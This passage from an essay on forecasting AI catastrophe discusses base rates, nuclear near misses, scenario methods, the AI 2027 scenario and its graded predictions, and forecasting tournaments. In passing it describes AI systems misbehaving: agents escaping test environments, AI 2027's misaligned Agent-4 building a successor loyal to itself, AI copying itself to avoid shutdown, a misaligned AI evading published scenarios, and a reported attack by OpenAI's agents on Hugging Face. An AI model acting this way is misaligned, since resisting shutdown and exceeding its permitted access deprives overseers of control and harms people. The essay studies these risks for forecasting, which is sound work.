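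These estimates still depend on judgement. The programme relied heavily on its reviewers to decide which reports to analyse, and it changed its models and criteria so often that Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends from its reports. Even so, it had advantages that AI forecasters lack. The law required operators to report failures, and inspectors worked at every plant. Developers report some AI incidents, but nobody has a comparable model of how the remaining safeguards would have performed.

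### Near misses in nuclear war

Nuclear war is closer to AI catastrophe in this respect, because the last safeguard is often a person's decision. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, begin by rejecting the simple base rate. One nuclear war in the 72 years since 1945 suggests a rate of 1 in 72 a year, but only one country had nuclear weapons during that war, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The rate also changes with international tensions. Several later incidents might have ended in war, so the true rate could be higher. The historical record may also be skewed, because a large enough war would have left few people to study it.

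They instead describe 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start. In six of them a state intends to strike first, and in the other eight it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. The total rate adds these two branches together:

λ<sub>NW</sub> = λ<sub>T</sub> × P<sub>T</sub> + λ<sub>F</sub> × P<sub>F</sub>

Here λ<sub>T</sub> is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that such a threat does provoke one. λ<sub>F</sub> is the rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P<sub>F</sub> is the probability that such a belief leads a state to launch.

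Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They declined to calculate a probability from these incidents because experts disagree about how close they came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its commander ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him, but by others, the submarine was never close to launching it.

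An earlier model by Martin Hellman, which the same paper describes, shows how much this matters. Hellman estimated how often a crisis like the Cuban one would lead to full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. From history he took a rate of 0.06 a year for events that could start such a crisis, and a one-in-three chance that they would. He had no record of how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that leads to full-scale war, so he gave each step a range of 10 to 50 per cent. The result runs from

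0.06 × 0.33 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02 per cent a year

to

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.5 per cent a year

Over fifty years, that range implies a chance of war between 1 and 22 per cent. All of this spread comes from the two steps that Hellman had to judge. The historical part is also uncertain because it rests on three events, and Baum and his colleagues point out that there could easily have been one or five.

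A longer list of near misses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose AI agents escape from their test environments 20 times a year without causing a catastrophe. If one escape in a thousand would lead to catastrophe, the risk is 2 per cent a year, but if the figure is one in a million, the risk is 0.002 per cent. The escapes only set an upper limit on the risk. After n harmless escapes in T years, the zero-events formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the probability that an escape leads to catastrophe. When this is multiplied by the rate of escapes, n/T, the number of escapes cancels out, and the result is 3/T a year, the same limit as from counting only the years without a catastrophe.

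Near misses add information only if investigators can establish how close each one came to disaster. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Officers eventually worked out that it had detected the rising moon. The incident could show that a computer error nearly started a war, or that people can be relied on to check the computer. To decide between these interpretations, a historian would need to know what evidence the officers had, how long they had to consider it, and what they would have done if the error had come during a crisis.

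### Is AI too different?

Some forecasters reject all these classes, arguing that no earlier technology could make plans, improve itself or work around people's attempts to stop it. Such reasoning has sometimes been right. In 1944 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have been wrong within a year.

But the physicists who expected an atomic bomb could say exactly what made it different. They had measured the energy released when a uranium atom splits and had produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942. By contrast, a forecaster can use the claim that "AI is different" to dismiss any precedent. If a sceptic points out that factories took decades to adopt electricity, or that earlier predictions of doom failed, the forecaster can always reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would be an exception, so no historical evidence could count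 against the forecast.

Steinhardt answers that base rates help to identify which differences are new. A forecaster can name each difference and look for past cases that share it. For example, AI resembles a virus in that it can copy itself, but computer worms have copied themselves across the internet since 1988 and none has killed a measurable share of humanity. Self-copying alone should therefore not raise the estimate much. The ability to pursue a plan against human opposition has no close precedent among machines, so a larger adjustment for that ability is easier to defend.

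Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1 per cent chance that a major new technology causes a catastrophe. They think AI's ability to plan makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, and that developers' ability to inspect and retrain their systems makes it half as likely. The estimate becomes 5 per cent. No past cases establish the factor of ten, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities based on so little evidence should not guide policy. Stating the factor does give critics a specific number to dispute. Forecasters who treat AI as an ordinary technology are using a factor of one, which they also need to justify.

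## Writing scenarios and knowing what they show

Counting past events can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. In 2025 no group of AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company, so a forecaster could identify that possibility only by imagining it. Scenario writers imagine such events deliberately, to explore a range of futures, test a plan, or predict what will happen.

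Writers who want to explore possible futures produce several scenarios that differ as much as possible. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, describes five possible worlds. Such a set succeeds if it covers the important kinds of future, even though most of its worlds will never exist.

Testing a plan requires a scenario that strains it. A fire drill with a blocked staircase is worth holding even if the staircase is almost never blocked. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, called for similar stress tests of AI policy proposals. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi rejects both plans that need superintelligence to arrive after 2027 and plans that have no fallback if it arrives later.

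When authors use a scenario as a prediction, they claim that events will roughly follow it, and readers can later check whether they did. If the prediction fails, the authors can't defend it by calling it a thought experiment. Authors can also use a scenario as a stress test, which critics can't refute by showing that the scenario is improbable.

### From variables to a story

A planner starts with the variables that would most affect the outcome. For a loss of control over AI, these might be the number of leading developers (one or several), the speed of progress (gradual or sudden), whether operators can shut the systems down, and what governments do (nothing, regulate, or merge all the projects into one). Combining these gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible futures.

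The planner then discards combinations that contradict themselves. A government can't have merged all the projects if several leading developers remain, and ruling out that pair of values removes 4 of the 24 futures. For a few of the remaining 20, the planner writes a sequence of events, working out who does what and why.

Finally, the planner marks the branch points, where a different decision or accident would have changed what happened next. In a scenario where hospitals can't switch off a dangerous system, one branch point might be the day they cancelled the contract for their old software.

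The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with five values each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations. Someone who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need more than eighteen years. Checking pairs of values is much faster, because ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 checks. But many combinations of all ten variables may remain after those checks. If 10% of the pairs of values are inconsistent, and they are scattered at random, about 85,000 combinations remain on average. If 20% are inconsistent, about 425 remain. The remaining combinations have no obvious contradictions, but they may still be improbable.

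Planners therefore have to choose a sample of possible futures, and the ones that come to mind first are a poor sample. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials drew from them. Mengesha and colleagues instead choose three two-valued variables for each type of threat and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Someone else might choose different variables, but readers can see which ones the team used.

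### How the authors built *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to predict a single course of events. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on the earlier scenario could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after that scenario came out. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where his co-authors included the superforecaster Eli Lifland.

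The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. They published the story in April 2025, along with numerical forecasts of computing power, the arrival of AI that can automate coding, the speed of progress after that, AI systems' possible goals, and security.

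In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival. The story branches in October 2027, when evidence leaks that OpenBrain's most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they keep using it, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other they shut it down and build systems they can understand better, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome.

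*AI 2027* didn't claim that events would match its story in detail. One of its assumptions is that AI systems come to value, for their own sake, things like power that are useful for almost any goal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

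The date was also less certain than the title suggests. Most of the authors thought the single most likely year was close to 2027, but even the most likely year can be improbable. Lifland thought an AI that outperforms the best human coders was equally likely to arrive before or after 2030.

A scenario can also unfold too quickly if its writer chooses the most likely next step each time. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and a 40 per cent chance of a six-month delay. The most likely result at every stage is no delay, so a scenario written this way has none. But the chance of completing all ten on time is 0.6 per cent, and the average total delay is two years.

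### The criticism of its timeline model

The strongest criticism of the numerical forecasts concerns the time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system can complete 50 per cent of the time. One version of the *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

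In June 2025 titotal objected that this assumption largely determines the answer. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only fifty months. Current ability therefore has little influence on the forecast. A system that starts with one-hour tasks needs ten doublings to reach tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, and one that starts with one-minute tasks needs only about six more.

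| Starting point | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50 months | 33 months |
| One minute | 80 months | 41 months |

If progress accelerates, making today's systems sixty times worse delays the result by only eight months. Titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for assuming acceleration, despite its large effect on the result, and that a graph they had shared didn't match their model.

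The authors corrected the errors they accepted but defended the acceleration. They argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, and that a system that could do everything people can would be able to handle tasks of any length. Neither argument establishes how quickly the doubling times should shorten.

By August 2026 the authors had moved some way towards their critics. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about the acceleration. It adds two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three,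 and the authors concede that they could have been unconsciously biased towards results that fitted their existing views.

Before publication, forecasters at FutureSearch adapted the original models and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. They recall finding the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were very close to reality.

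### How the predictions have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its scenario, reported in February 2026 that progress on the measures that could be quantified had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
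| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Lead over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 per cent. Progress in time horizons was 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against a typical path from their original model, but 66 per cent against the path on their faulty graph.

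They used the result to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario placed the start of a rapid takeoff around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. They then delayed it to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Adjusting the dates this way assumes that events will still happen in roughly the same order.

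In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent in his own forecast. Part of the increase may have come from no longer grading older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Individual measures can also change quickly. In February the authors graded company valuations at 44 per cent of the predicted pace, but a few months later one of them reported on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations were about on schedule.

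The August assessment also identified clear misses. In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority, but the assessment found no sign of this. According to the assessment, American developers had also not reached the level of security in the story, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, made a larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI was already speeding up research by as much as it did five months later in the scenario. All the authors now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately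 slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

The new figure measures one thing at one company, while the earlier grades averaged many predictions, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is now five months ahead. METR also said that an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. In response to the update, thezvi put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

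### Why the pace doesn't confirm the ending

The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, so nothing its authors graded in 2025 or 2026 is evidence for the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone over the one in which people stop Agent-4. Choosing between them requires evidence about what goals AI systems acquire, whether developers would notice the wrong ones, and how they would respond.

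Evidence about the pace of AI progress can still affect a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30 per cent chance, and thinks catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance if progress is fast and a 5 per cent chance if it is slow. The overall risk is 9.5 per cent. If accurate predictions lead the forecaster to raise the chance of fast progress to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises to 17 per cent. But the forecaster has learned nothing new about the 20 per cent figure, which is what most of the argument over catastrophe is about.

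A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that the authors can compare benchmark scores and revenue with their predictions, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Some of the statements about alignment were also easy to get right. For example, the authors acknowledge that their description of developers training models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

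### Detail makes a story more believable and less probable

Adding an event to a scenario can never make it more probable, because every future that matches the longer scenario also matches the shorter one. If a scenario has twenty details, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 12 per cent. But detail makes a scenario easier to picture, and people often mistake that ease for evidence that it will happen.

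Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they described Linda, a 31-year-old who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be true unless the first is, yet 85 per cent of the students thought it was more likely.

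Critics, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have argued that some people take "bank teller" in this question to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. This explanation works less well for a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations.

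| Event to estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% |
| California earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means. Students gave the estimates for floods. In both cases, people gave the more specific event a higher probability, apparently because the added event explained how the other could happen.

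Someone who had forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods has good reason to raise their estimate for floods after reading about such a case. But their estimate for all floods must still be at least as high as their estimate for floods caused by earthquakes, because the total includes them. Likewise, a persuasive story about a stolen model could reasonably raise someone's estimate of catastrophe, but they should not rate a catastrophe caused by that theft as more probable than catastrophe from any cause.

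Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when they think in numbers of cases. In a question about heart attacks, about two thirds of participants made it when they estimated percentages, but only about a quarter did when they estimated how many out of 100 men fitted each description. A scenario writer can do the same by imagining 100 futures and estimating how many include a catastrophe, then how many of those include it happening as described.

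### When every scenario seems likely

Forecasters who write several scenarios to avoid becoming attached to one can end up giving them probabilities that are too high in total. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which specialists estimated the probabilities of different futures for a country, such as whether Canada would stay united or break up. The specialists then worked through scenarios leading to various outcomes. As they imagined how each outcome could happen, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1.

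The exercise misled some of the best forecasters the most. Tetlock calls experts "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and "hedgehogs" if they explain most things with one. Foxes usually forecast more accurately, but their probabilities rose further in the exercise because they were more willing to take each new scenario seriously. Hedgehogs more readily dismissed scenarios that conflicted with their main idea.

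A forecaster can correct the total by scaling the probabilities down. If three mutually exclusive futures have estimates of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, the total is 150, and dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27. This works only if the three cover every possibility, and it assumes that the forecaster inflated them all in the same proportion. If the forecaster wrote a detailed story for only one of them, most of the reduction should probably come from that estimate. A forecaster who records the estimates before anyone writes a story can see which ones the writing changed.

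### Writers and underwriters

Despite these biases, forecasters who refuse to write scenarios also err, because they leave out every route that nobody has seen happen. *AI 2027* suggested that training AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. Fifteen months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The scenario had given readers a reason to consider such an attack, though not a reliable probability for one.

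Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to keep this benefit while limiting the effect of vivid detail. One team writes scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. They model this on an exercise under an American law on terrorism insurance, in which officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Officials specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. No such attack has happened, but insurers could work out which of their customers' buildings lay in the caesium's path.

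Carpenter and his colleagues divide possible catastrophes into events that people have observed, events that people have imagined but not observed, and events that nobody has imagined. Each round of their process is meant to move an event out of the unimagined group:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a stated period and the loss if it happens, while also taking account of any real events.
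3. The agency combines these estimates with those for earlier scenarios and observed events, then publishes the story and the new total.
4. The agency writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. The scenario includes points where someone could intervene. For example, if the AI developer detected the original request, security agencies could check laboratories for the ingredients before the terrorist made the weapon.

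They also calculate what an analyst misses by not writing scenarios. Let λ be how often the catastrophe happens per year, ξ the average loss when it does, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. The analyst then underestimates the expected annual loss by an average of

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose an attack would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $40 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25 per cent chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, leave $150 million a year out of the estimated loss.

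This calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as correct. Carpenter and his colleagues also consider errors, but they initially assume that the errors average zero. Tetlock's results suggest that they might not. Suppose the agency writes 100 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the underwriters assign each one 1 in 1,000 because they are reluctant to go lower. The estimated total will be 10 per cent a year when it should be 1 per cent, and each new scenario will make the error larger.

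Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is supposed to prevent this. The writers try to imagine the worst, and the underwriters, who have no stake in the story, can give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and his colleagues show mathematically that separation helps if the underwriters become sceptical enough as the imagined disasters grow larger. But they don't test the process, and underwriters can't check their estimates of unprecedented events against past claims.

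The process has other limits that its designers acknowledge. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar or dramatic events, so no number of rounds guarantees that they will find the most important scenario. A misaligned AI could also read the published scenarios and choose a route they don't cover. Keeping some scenarios secret might help, but then fewer people could prepare for them or correct mistakes in them.

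### Preparing for a range of crises

Governments can use scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, planners did not prepare for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. They suggest instead asking which capabilities a government would need across many different crises.

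The team applied its method to four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For loss of control, the three variables were whether a few or many organisations have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. The team planned to rate 65 government capabilities, such as cutting off a system's computing power, across a library of 28 scenarios. Raters would ask whether a capability would be needed, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, what harm it would do, and whether a government could improvise it in time.

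Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated so far, with no substitute for any of them, while biological attacks required few. But the team reports that scenarios within a class varied about as much as the classes differed from one another. Suppose, for example, that three cyberattacks require 2, 6 and 10 capabilities, and three losses of control require 4, 8 and 12. The class averages, 6 and 8, differ by only 2, but scenarios in the same class differ by as much as 8. A government that prepared for one typical cyberattack could therefore be badly unprepared for another.

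The finding is preliminary. Members of the research team gave the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability in each scenario, and they published no figures for the variation. They had also chosen scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class, which probably explains some of the variation.

Scenario writers still influence the ranking when probabilities are left out. A capability that is useful in 20 of the 28 scenarios will rank above one that is useful in 5, even if those 5 describe the most likely crises. Adding ten more cyberattack scenarios to the library would move cyber defences up the list even if the danger hadn't changed.

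## Testing a forecast before the outcome is known

Nobody can fully check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 until 2100, and even then a single outcome would be little evidence of whether the forecast probability was accurate. If the century ended safely, that would be consistent with forecasts of both 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

Weather forecasters can check their accuracy because they make thousands of forecasts and soon learn the results. If it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, they are well calibrated at that level. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can show a model of AI risk is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. AI risk forecasters can still look at how well people did on questions with known answers, agree on early signs that should change a forecast,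 and test single conditions by experiment.

### Scoring earlier questions

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event 80 per cent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average score is better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

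From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts and then refined them in teams. The topics included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute and Hadshar report these median estimates for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
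|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups agreed more about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

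The institute couldn't score answers about 2050 or 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. *Improving judgments of existential risk* defends this method by arguing that if careful thought moves people towards the truth, anyone trying to predict what careful people will conclude should think carefully too.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent in the top fifth of experts, compared with 3 per cent among all experts, and 0.088 per cent in the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38 per cent among all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. The top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they predicted one another more accurately, perhaps as a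 result of being a small community whose members often talk. Rewarding people for matching the group also can't expose an error that the whole group shares.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

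| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

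The forecasters underestimated change in some areas but were too optimistic about others, such as green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation.

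The correlations between participants' short-range scores and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so a reader can't use the scores to decide between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

The experts did better on the questions about AI, but that is not enough to conclude that their higher estimates of risk deserve more trust. The four results in the table share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they amount to much less than four independent tests. Someone can also be right about the speed of progress and wrong about its dangers. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6. The superforecasters' estimate was still a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement must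 come from something other than how soon AGI arrives.

### Do experts still underestimate AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

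A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five (33 per cent), while each of the four best earlier models had solved one (7 per cent). Together, those four had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems could solve, which makes the jump in scores look less dramatic.

The panel's next estimate of this kind also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked about a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

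Other forecasters have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed AI Digest's forecasting survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7 per cent. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Overall, the evidence suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks, but the size of the error varies too much between tests for anyone to correct a forecast by a fixed percentage.

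### Choosing indicators in advance

An indicator is more useful if the forecaster says beforehand how much it would change the estimate. Otherwise, they can look at almost any news and decide that it is what they expected. Suppose the indicator is that an independent laboratory finds an AI system copying itself to other computers to avoid shutdown by 2030. A forecaster gives this a 20 per cent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if it happens and 2.5 per cent if it doesn't. The forecast today must then be

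0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 3% + 2% = 5%

Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a forecaster might say 5 per cent today and plan to say 15 per cent if an indicator of danger appears, but still 5 per cent if it doesn't. If the indicator has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, the later estimates average 7 per cent, so the forecaster has made a mistake. Forecasters who plan to raise their estimates if the indicator appears must also plan to lower them if it doesn't.

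The same numbers imply that the indicator appears in 0.20 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 60 per cent, of futures that end in catastrophe and in about 18 per cent of the others. A forecaster may find these figures easier to judge than the original ones. If 60 per cent seems too low because a catastrophe without this warning is hard to imagine, at least one of the original numbers needs to change.

Researchers can also use indicators to narrow a disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading and holding discussions in writing and on video calls. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were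 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort or understanding doesn't easily explain the result.

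Participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while years without one would reassure the concerned participants. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a typical pair's 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5 per cent.

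The arithmetic of indicators partly explains why the figure is so low. Suppose two forecasters put the risk at 20 and 1 per cent, and both give an indicator a 20 per cent chance of appearing:

| | Indicator appears | Indicator doesn't appear | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 37 | 14.5 | 19 |

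Both forecasters would change their forecasts substantially in response to the indicator, but the expected gap between them would still be 19 points. People can expect an indicator to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is to appear, so that the result surprises one of them more than the other. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that if a single question could settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

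Much of this disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The two groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

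The later attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for, although the agents showed no sign of seeking lasting power and OpenAI could still shut them down. Forecasters in either group who had not settled in advance what would count as evidence could easily read the attack as confirming what they already believed.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the projects usually produced a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The sample included only people who had finished a project, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

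Forecasters can also estimate how much a test result would change their predictions before anybody runs the test. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how AI progress and society would change given various hypothetical evaluation results. If the forecasts would be the same whatever the result, the evaluation may not be worth its cost.

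### Testing one condition by experiment

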